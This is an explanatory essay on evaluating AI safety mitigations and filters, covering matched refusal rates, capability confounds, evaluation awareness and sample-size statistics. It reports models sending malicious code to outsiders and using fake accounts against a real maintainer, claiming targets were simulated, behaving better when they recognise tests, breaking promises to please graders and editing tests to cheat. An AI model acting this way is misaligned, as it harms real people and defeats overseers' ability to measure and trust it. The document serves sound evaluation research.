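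Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain facts. *ICCU* (2026) includes two simple baselines for it, a prompted filter and a classifier, which refuse questions about the forbidden subject and leave the model unchanged. For a chatbot on a company's website, refusing the question may be as good as forgetting the answer. But if anyone can download the model, users can remove the filter, so a method that removes the knowledge itself may be worth having even if it scores no better than the baselines.

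### Who tunes the rival

If a developer spends a month adjusting a new filter and an afternoon installing the one it is compared with, the test may only measure the difference in effort. Sponsors of antipsychotic trials could likewise put a competitor's drug at a disadvantage when they chose its dose.

The obvious remedy is to tune both equally, but this can take a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one standard attack, at its usual settings, runs the target model 256,000 times for each harmful request. Testers can't avoid this by copying old results, because small details of the setup change the results too much. When Beyer and colleagues ran this attack on one model in several reasonable ways, its success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent, and it fell to 47 percent when they left out the model's standard background instructions.

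Equal tuning is also hard to define. Twenty trials are plenty for tuning a filter with one adjustable threshold but far too few for a training method with ten settings. If the testers give each method equal hours instead, the person who built a method will get more out of each hour than someone new to it.

Giving every filter the same stated tuning budget deals with much of this problem. The testers might allow each filter 20 settings, two days of an engineer's time and the same 200 practice requests, none of which appear in the final test. They should publish the best result so far after each setting, so that readers can see whether the rival was still improving when the budget ran out. The conclusion then applies to customers who can spend two days on tuning, and most customers may not spend longer than that.

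The other remedy is to let the rival method's supporters tune it. Something like this happened after *AxBench*, when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal, in defence of sparse autoencoders. They chose features by checking which ones became active on posts that users had tagged with a given topic on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They also tuned each feature's strength separately. On several forums, the sparse autoencoders then scored about as well as Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, though they still did worse than prompting.

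Jørgensen and Hansen sensibly developed their method on seven forums and one layer of the model, then tested it on four other forums and another layer. But they also changed the topics, keeping only those that best matched a feature. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on the old ones, possibly because the new ones were simpler. The LoRA score came from the old topics, so the sparse autoencoders may have tied with LoRA partly because their test was easier. Prompting was the only other method tested on the new topics, and it scored higher than the sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that this gap had mostly closed on the part of the score that measures whether the topic appears.

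The two teams' papers even disagree about how the original tuning was done. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for every feature, but *AxBench* reports choosing a strength for each concept. With a published tuning log, readers could check which account is correct.

Supporters can find improvements that a neutral tester missed, but they should have to use the same test items as everyone else. This is a smaller step than having both sides design the whole test.

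Jørgensen and Hansen also say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow prompts. A customer has no reason to care about that, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether a feature represents baseball, since prompting a model about baseball can't show this.

### Removing the active part

Suppose a company's filter blocks requests that look dangerous and adds a safety reminder to the rest, and successful attacks fall from 60 to 20. The reminder could account for most of that fall. To find out, a tester can keep the reminder but block the same share of requests at random. If about 20 attacks still succeed, choosing requests that look dangerous adds little or nothing.

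The substitute used for comparison depends on the mitigation. If the mitigation is a sentence in the model's instructions, the tester can replace it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, which shows whether any change to the instructions would have had the same effect. If the mitigation is extra training on careful refusals, the tester can give another copy of the model the same amount of training on unrelated examples.

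Jørgensen and Hansen removed parts of their own method in this way. One part estimated how strongly each feature affects what the model writes, and was used to discard features that would probably be useless for steering. Removing it made only a modest difference, which surprised them because the rest of the method relied on correlations between features and topics, and these may not show what a feature does to the model's output.

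A mitigation that fails such a test may still work. Even if the reminder was responsible for the whole improvement, 40 fewer attacks succeeded, and a critic has refuted only the company's explanation. But the explanation matters when conditions change. Customers who switch off the reminder to save money, believing that the filter stops the attacks, would lose their protection.

### Setting filters to refuse equally often

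Filters are hard to compare if one is stricter than the other. Suppose filters A and B each score every request for danger and block those above a threshold chosen by the filter's maker. Testers run the same attack on 100 harmful goals and send 1,000 harmless requests.

| Setting | Filter | Harmless requests refused, out of 1,000 | Harmful goals achieved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | A | 100 | 6 |
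| As sold | B | 20 | 12 |
| Matched | A | 20 | 21 |
| Matched | B | 20 | 12 |

At the threshold its maker chose, detector A looks twice as good as detector B, but it refuses five times as many harmless requests. When the testers raise A's threshold until it refuses only 20 harmless requests, the same number as B, A lets through 21 attacks and B lets through 12. A looked better only because its maker had chosen a stricter setting.

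The testers should agree on the shared refusal rate in advance, because a different rate could reverse the filters' ranking again. They should set the thresholds using one group of harmless requests and check them on another. They also need to adapt the attack again after moving a threshold. If B only outputs yes or no, the testers can adjust A to match B's refusal rate. If neither filter is adjustable, they should report both numbers for each and accept that there may be no winner.

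Published comparisons often don't match the detectors' false positive rates. In the results from Shi and colleagues, Protect AI's filter missed fewer planted instructions than DataSentinel, but it wrongly flagged 28.4 percent of clean data while DataSentinel flagged 0.1 percent, so we can't tell from these figures which detector is better. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 made fewer mistakes of both kinds than Protect AI's filter, so that comparison needs no matching.

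Luo and Han's results for a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, have the same difficulty. One combination of filters lowered attack success by 92.3 percent but refused 8.0 percent of 250 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Another lowered attack success by 90.4 percent and refused 1.2 percent of those requests. At equal refusal rates, the second might well lower attack success more.

In the extreme case, a filter refuses everything. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to decide whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If π is the share of records that really are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets:

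F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. On a test where 90 percent of the requests are harmful, a program that flags every request would score 0.947. Including such a program as a baseline takes little effort and shows whether the score rewards indiscriminate refusal.

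### When a better model gets the credit

Companies often launch a new model and a new filter together. Suppose 60 attacks in 100 succeeded against the old model with no filter, and 20 succeed against the new model with the filter. If 25 would succeed against the new model without the filter, then the filter accounts for only 5 points of the 40-point improvement, and the new model accounts for the other 35. The company can measure the filter's effect by also running the attacks against the new model with the filter off.

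In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether more capable models also do better on safety benchmarks. They measured the capability of 26 chat models by combining each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score. The correlation with capability was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a developer could raise its "safety" scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model.

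On three tests of resistance to attack, however, the correlations with capability ranged from -0.28 to -0.43, so more capable models tended to do slightly worse. A good filter on a newer model could look useless because the model was easier to attack than the older one.

Wang and colleagues tested the relationship again on models from 2024 and 2025. Resistance to attack had almost no correlation with general knowledge across 21 models (0.08). The correlation was 0.34 across a larger group of 41, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The correlation between general knowledge and recognising harmless records as harmless fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20. Because these results are so unstable, testers can't use a correlation from an old study to correct a new comparison and have to hold the model fixed instead.

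Low capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful tasks, scores how much of each task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks, and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable, had the best AgentHarm score. It may have refused the tasks or failed at them, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. A mitigation that made an agent less capable would do well on this benchmark too, so testers should also check how well the agent completes similar but harmless tasks.

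An improvement in safety can be real even if it correlates with capability. A more capable model may refuse more of the right requests because it understands them better. A customer choosing between two complete chatbots can ignore the cause, but it matters to someone deciding whether to buy a safety filter, because the improvement may have come from the model instead.

Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will keep to a rule of holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because they can get better scores by breaking it. They prefer measures that are insensitive to capability. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score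 can still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, but across models it mostly reflects differences in accuracy.

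## When the model may recognise the test

A filter works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a mitigation that tries to change the model's own behaviour, such as training against deception, may not. The model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use and behave better in the test.

Suppose the company also sells an agent that writes software, and trains it to admit when it cannot finish a task. To test this training, the tester tempts the agent rather than attacking it. The tester gives it a job that it can't complete honestly, leaves it an easy way to fake success, and counts how often it fakes success. If the rate falls from 27 percent before the training to 8 percent afterwards, the agent may have become more honest, or it may have become better at spotting this kind of test. Researchers call a model's recognition that someone is testing it evaluation awareness, whether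 or not the model mentions this in its reasoning.

### How recognition lowers the score

Let a be the share of test situations that the model recognises as tests. Then:

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose the agent fakes success 2 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 30 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises one test in ten, the measured rate is 27.2 percent. If training changes nothing except that the agent now recognises eight in ten, the measured rate falls to 7.6 percent. Customers whose work doesn't look like a test will still get faked results 30 percent of the time.

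Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test may leave an unrepresentative sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, said it suspected a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Discarding those transcripts would leave the more ordinary scenarios, where the temptation to misbehave may be weaker. Anthropic maintained that its models were safe but called the finding an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

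Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. In that study, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking its grader into account in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned grading.

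Training against bad conduct can make this worse if the model learns what graders look for. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied a mitigation for scheming. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training, as one would expect if it had partly learned how to satisfy a grader. Højmark and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, call this preliminary support for that explanation.

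### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

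Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Perhaps it would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident offline. They started from the model's own summary of its work just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the responses to its actions.

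With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore can't be the whole explanation.

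Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But this result depends partly on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a file written for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All 15 kinds of invalid reason the researchers listed favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task. So when a model writes that it is in a simulation, a tester shouldn't assume that this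 belief caused what it did next, because the model may have settled on the belief to justify its actions.

### Why newer models did better

The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, with the companies' protective filters switched off. In each challenge, the model had an approved target and a record of failed attempts on it, and might attack an outsider instead.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main kind of reason given when it did not |
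|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
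| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their scores are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical difficulties, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reasons, but it and the other newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 percent of transcripts.

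XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and the institute as disagreeing about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. But Järviniemi and colleagues claim only that their results can't rule out recognition. That seems right, because the drop from 60 percent to nearly zero came with a large rise in awareness, and the study compares whole models that differ in many other ways.

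Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of awareness that can bias a result in opposite directions. A model may falsely pass if it recognises that its conduct is being tested and behaves better than it would in real use. It may falsely fail if it recognises that its surroundings are simulated and behaves worse because its actions there can't hurt anyone.

The institute nevertheless advises evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person. In four other incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real may behave badly when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

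### Two tests that disagree about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did very well on OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their permitted limits, but badly on UK AISI's. OpenAI built its test after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The test gives models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they go beyond the targets they are allowed to attack. UK AISI's results for Astra and the other model OpenAI tested point the other way. UK AISI first published this finding in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

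| Test | What it counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Going beyond the permitted targets | 48% | 0% |
| UK AISI's | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 7% | 32% |

The two tests use different situations and count different things, so both results can be correct. In the institute's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of transcripts that the responses to its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It may also have attacked more because it thought nobody was there. If so, the institute's test overstates the danger, though the attacks still broke the instructions. Alternatively, OpenAI's test may have resembled situations in the model's training more closely than the institute's did. Anyone who saw only one of these tests would confidently draw the opposite conclusion about the new model from someone who saw only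 the other.

A third result comes from a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra showed about half as many signs of serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks drawn from real work are less likely to look like a test, but few of them give a model much incentive to misbehave, so the sample could still miss a rare and serious failure. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests.

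*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests it was less likely to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, though extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool greatly reduced this. The model also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to passages of the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If this awareness improves conduct in tests, equal scores could hide somewhat worse conduct elsewhere. The omissions are harder to explain this way, since mentioning the missing file would probably make a better impression on an evaluator.

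### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to tell a model's possible motives apart by changing its beliefs. During training, a program called a grader scores the model's answers. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. They should behave differently if they believe the grader rewards one thing and the developers want another.

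The simplest experiment concerns coding style, for example whether a program builds a list in one compact line or with a longer loop. The team generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers the compact style and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies programming tasks and compared their styles:

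gap = (compact style when the grader wants it and the leadership does not) − (compact style when the leadership wants it and the grader does not)

If the model favours the compact style regardless of the grader, both terms rise together and the gap stays at zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. For most results, the researchers compared log-odds instead of percentages, because percentages can hide an effect when the model already uses a style nearly always or nearly never.

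Stating the preferences in the prompt instead of in documents would have taken far fewer resources, but models may treat such a statement as a test. In one example, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. The documents also have to describe both the users' and the grader's preferences. In early experiments where they described only one side's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it.

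The team next studied honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but finishing the task then turns out to require it. They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
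|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the other version's on what it thought the grader wanted, but a tester who saw only the 9 percent might think it was the more honest of the two. The same pattern appeared in a second task, from the anti-scheming study, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

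These results come from a single training run. On coding style, the tendency to side with the grader grew clearly in two of the four main task sets, but the evidence from the other two was mixed. The documents may also have changed more than the intended belief, since both sets of documents made the early version break its promise far less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. This should affect the gap between the two copies less than it affects either copy's rate, because both were trained on such text. Højmark and colleagues label their striking transcripts as cherry-picked and base their conclusions on rates, which answers part of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of scheming research.

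The study's design could also be used to test a mitigation, though nobody in the study did so. The company could train its agent to admit failure, then teach one copy that graders reward honesty and another that they reward finished work. If the second copy goes back to faking results, the training has mostly taught the agent what graders like. If neither copy fakes results, the case for the mitigation is stronger, but only if the agent actually absorbed the false belief about graders. The team had to adjust its documents and training many times to get reliable results. It acknowledges that with a new model, finding no difference between the copies might only mean that the method had failed.

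### Models with planted flaws

The team first checked its method on models with known motives, which researchers call model organisms. These serve as positive controls, like the planted flaws used to test whether an attack is competent. The team trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please.

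On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users seemed to side slightly with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy, not the method. The original model already favoured the grader, and the copy had moved towards users by comparison. Separate checks had also shown that this copy had learned its preference least well. This is a reasonable defence, but people who build a test can usually find a fault in a control when the test gives the wrong result on it. The defence would be more convincing if Højmark and colleagues had decided before running the test how well a copy must have learned its preference to count as a control.

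Two further controls were models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which had rewarded them for passing software tests until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues hadn't built these models, but they knew which ones cheated. Averaged over three comparisons, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

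In a blind auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model, and investigators who haven't been told what it is try to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) played such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They used invented documents to give a model beliefs about what the programs that score it prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. In December 2025, UK AISI published a later game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test.

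A fair game needs sound models as well as flawed ones, or an investigator could win by calling every model flawed. Suppose investigators examine ten of each, and report a flaw in eight of the flawed models and one of the sound ones. A report of a flaw is eight times as likely for a flawed model as for a sound one, and a clean report is 4.5 times as likely for a sound model as for a flawed one. If the investigators later give the company's agent a clean report, that is useful but modest evidence that the agent is sound. If they had found only two of the ten planted flaws, with the same single false alarm, a clean report would be almost no evidence.

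These figures apply to natural flaws only if natural flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones. Researchers have disputed this sort of inference at least since *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to deceive and found that the deception survived safety training. Their result shows that safety training can fail to remove an existing flaw, but not how often ordinary training produces such a flaw or whether one that arose by itself would be as persistent.

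Planted flaws could make a test either easier or harder than natural flaws would. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the preferences they planted are shallow patterns, because they come from a fairly small amount of training on examples. Shallow flaws may be easier to find, which would make an auditing method look better than it is, and easier to remove, which would do the same for a mitigation. But someone who plants a flaw can work hard to hide it, whereas a natural flaw may show up in many parts of a model's behaviour.

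The best response is probably to use several kinds of flaw. Redwood's models are closer to natural ones than the three that learned from examples, because their cheating emerged from the rewards. The versions of o3 are closer still, since they come from a developer's own training run, but researchers have no independent answer to check results against. There is some reason to trust a method on the third kind if it works on the first two, and none if it fails to find even a crude planted flaw.

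### Designing the tempting situation

The tester should use situations that played no part in the training. Changing the names in an old scenario isn't enough, because the agent may have learned to be honest only in scenarios of that kind. If the company trained it on broken software tests, the tester could use a missing invoice or an experiment with disappointing results. The company also shouldn't use the results to choose among several versions of its training, since that would make the test part of the training. An outsider could write the situations and hold some back for testing later models.

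The untrained agent must sometimes misbehave in the test situation, or the mitigation will have nothing to improve. In November 2025, UK AISI found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In tests reported in April 2026, it checked whether models would continue sabotage attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, though UK AISI urged caution because evaluation awareness was increasing.

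Testers also have to check how realistic their scenarios are. They will miss some suspicion if they only read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 rarely wrote while working that its conduct was being tested, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. The question may prompt that answer, so testers should also ask it after genuine tasks. If the model calls 45 percent of those tests as well, testers can learn little from its answers about how realistic the scenarios are.

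A model can find clues in the computer environment as well as in the test's story. In another experiment, UK AISI put an AI agent in a closed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member. But a test shouldn't give the model real access to make it more realistic. After the July incident, the institute stressed that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

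Finally, the tester can vary the clues that a situation is a test. Each situation would come in two versions with the same temptation. One would have typical signs of a test, such as a conveniently placed password, and the other would have as few as possible. The tester would give the agent both versions before and after its training. The figures below are invented.

| Agent | Fakes success when there are many signs of a test | Fakes success when there are few |
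|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 30% |
| After training that made it more honest | 1% | 4% |
| After training that taught it to recognise tests | 1% | 28% |

A company that used only the first version would get the same result from both kinds of training. Changing the clues may also change the temptation, so the tester should try several different clues and make some edits unrelated to testing. The tester should record how often the agent suspects a test in each version. If it suspects one nearly every time, even when there are few signs, low rates in both columns can't show which kind of training it received.

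## How many trials are needed and what result counts

A well-designed test can still give the wrong answer by chance if it is too small. Suppose the company has retrained its chatbot, and the critic's attack now works on only 10 percent of harmful requests with the filter off. The company says the filter cuts this to 5 percent. Before the final test, the two sides have to agree on how many requests to use and which results would count for or against the company's claim.

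Official guidance only partly covers how many trials are needed and what result counts. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to choose the number of test items by power analysis, which calculates how likely a test is to detect an effect of a given size, but it does not cover attacks on safeguards. The latest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. People who test filters therefore have to take most of their statistical methods from other sources.

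### Enough requests to detect a halving

Suppose the tester attacks one set of requests with the filter off and a separate set with it on. Each set is one arm of the test. By convention, testers accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when the filter does nothing. They also want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the size claimed, which statisticians call 80 percent power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of test questions. If p₁ is the success rate without the filter and p₂ the rate with it, the formula for two separate sets becomes:

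requests per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For a fall from 10 to 5 percent, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so the test needs about 430 requests per arm.

| Success rate without the filter | Success rate with the filter | Requests needed per arm |
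|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20 |
| 60% | 30% | 40 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |

A halving of the attack success rate is much harder to detect when few attacks succeed without the filter. Twenty requests per arm were enough for the old chatbot, where the filter cut successes from 60 to 20 percent. For the new chatbot, even 100 requests per arm would detect a real halving only about 27 percent of the time. A critic who ran that test would have about a 73 percent chance of finding "no significant effect" even if the filter worked as well as the company says.

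### Attacking the same requests twice

The test usually needs fewer requests if the tester tries to get each one answered both with and without the filter. Some requests are easy and others are nearly hopeless, so if the two arms use different requests, one may get more of the easy ones by chance. Using the same requests in both arms removes that source of error.

What matters then is how often the two outcomes differ. Let b be the share of requests on which the attack works only without the filter, and c the share on which it works only with the filter. The second can happen because chatbots answer somewhat at random. The filter's effect is b − c, and:

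requests = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

| Works only without the filter (b) | Works only with the filter (c) | Requests needed | Attacks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 150 | 300 |
| 7% | 2% | 275 | 550 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 430 | 860 |

The effect is five points in every row. In the last row, success on a request with the filter off doesn't predict success with it on, so the tester needs as many attacks as with two separate sets of requests. Miller expects even unrelated models to agree somewhat on which questions are hard, so using the same questions for both should improve precision without extra trials. In one of Miller's worked examples, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

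Human attackers complicate a comparison of the same requests with the filter on and off, because someone who has attacked a request with the filter off has learned something about that request. The tester can have half of the attackers start with the filter on, or assign the two versions to different people. The attack should still change between the versions if it has to adapt to the filter.

### No successes in 300 attempts

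Suppose the company runs 300 harmful requests through the filtered chatbot and none of them gets a harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. In general, after n independent trials without a harmful answer, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the company would need 3,000 trials without a harmful answer. A single harmful answer in the 300 trials would raise the bound from 1 to about 1.6 percent.

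The bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the company took them from its own customers' logs, the bound covers requests from those customers but not from an attacker, who doesn't draw requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past the filter. There is a 97 percent chance that 300 random phrasings will all fail, but a program that tries 30,000 has a 95 percent chance of finding one that works, and a program that learns from each refusal may need far fewer. The fixed attack that Nasr and colleagues ran against GPT-5 Mini always failed, but repeating it any number of times would not have put a bound on the success rate of their adaptive attack.

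To bound the success rate of attackers who search for a way past the filter, the tester has to count attackers instead of requests. If 30 people, working separately, each spend a weekend trying to get past it and none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on the share of similar people who would succeed in a weekend. That is a much weaker assurance than a 1 percent bound, even if the 30 people sent thousands of requests between them.

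### Repeating the same request

A company that needs 430 trials per arm but has only 43 requests may be tempted to try each one ten times. The ten attempts are not independent evidence, because a request that works once is likely to work again. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if attempts at the same request are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if they always agree. With m attempts at each request, the variance of the average success rate grows by the design effect:

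design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for ten attempts is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 430 attempts then give as much information as about 78 independent ones (430 / 5.5). With two separate sets of requests, the chance of detecting the fall from 10 to 5 percent drops from 80 percent to about 22 percent. Analysing the 430 attempts as if they were independent would hide this problem, because the confidence interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

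Repeating each request still helps a little. With ten attempts at each, the tester would need about 240 requests per arm instead of 430, but would have to run 2,400 attempts per arm. With a hundred attempts at each, the tester would still need about 217 requests, so there is little point in going much beyond ten. These figures apply to the average success rate per attempt, not to the share of requests that succeed at least once.

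Related requests cause the same problem as repeated ones. Twenty paraphrases of a question about one poison, or 50 attacks from one template, form a cluster. On three sets of questions, Miller compared the usual standard errors with ones that allow for clusters. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the correct standard error was about three times as large as the usual one, so those questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correct standard error was only 10 percent larger. Testers therefore have to estimate the effect of clustering from their data. The simplest method is to average the results within each cluster and calculate the standard error across those averages.

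The value of repeats also depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's AI 800-3 publication from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. Trying each of the 43 requests a thousand times will measure very precisely how well the filter handles those 43, but leave a lot of uncertainty about how it handles others. The company's claim is about requests in general, so it needs the second kind of estimate, which has a wider interval.

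Some testers try to remove randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always gives the same answer. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variance between questions, which can't be reduced by repeating each question.

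### The best of twenty attacks

A critic will normally try several attacks and report the one that worked best. Suppose a filter halves the true success rate of every attack, from 10 percent to 5 percent, and the critic tries 20 attacks with the filter on, each on its own 100 requests. By luck, the best will score about 9 percent on average, and there is a 44 percent chance that at least one will score 10 percent or more. The critic could then report that the filter does nothing.

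The critic is right to look for the best attack, since real attackers will too. But the critic should measure that attack's success rate on fresh requests that weren't used to choose it. If the attack only looked better than the others by luck, its rate will fall back towards 5 percent. The critic should also choose only once, because trying the second-best attack after a disappointing result makes the fresh requests part of the selection.

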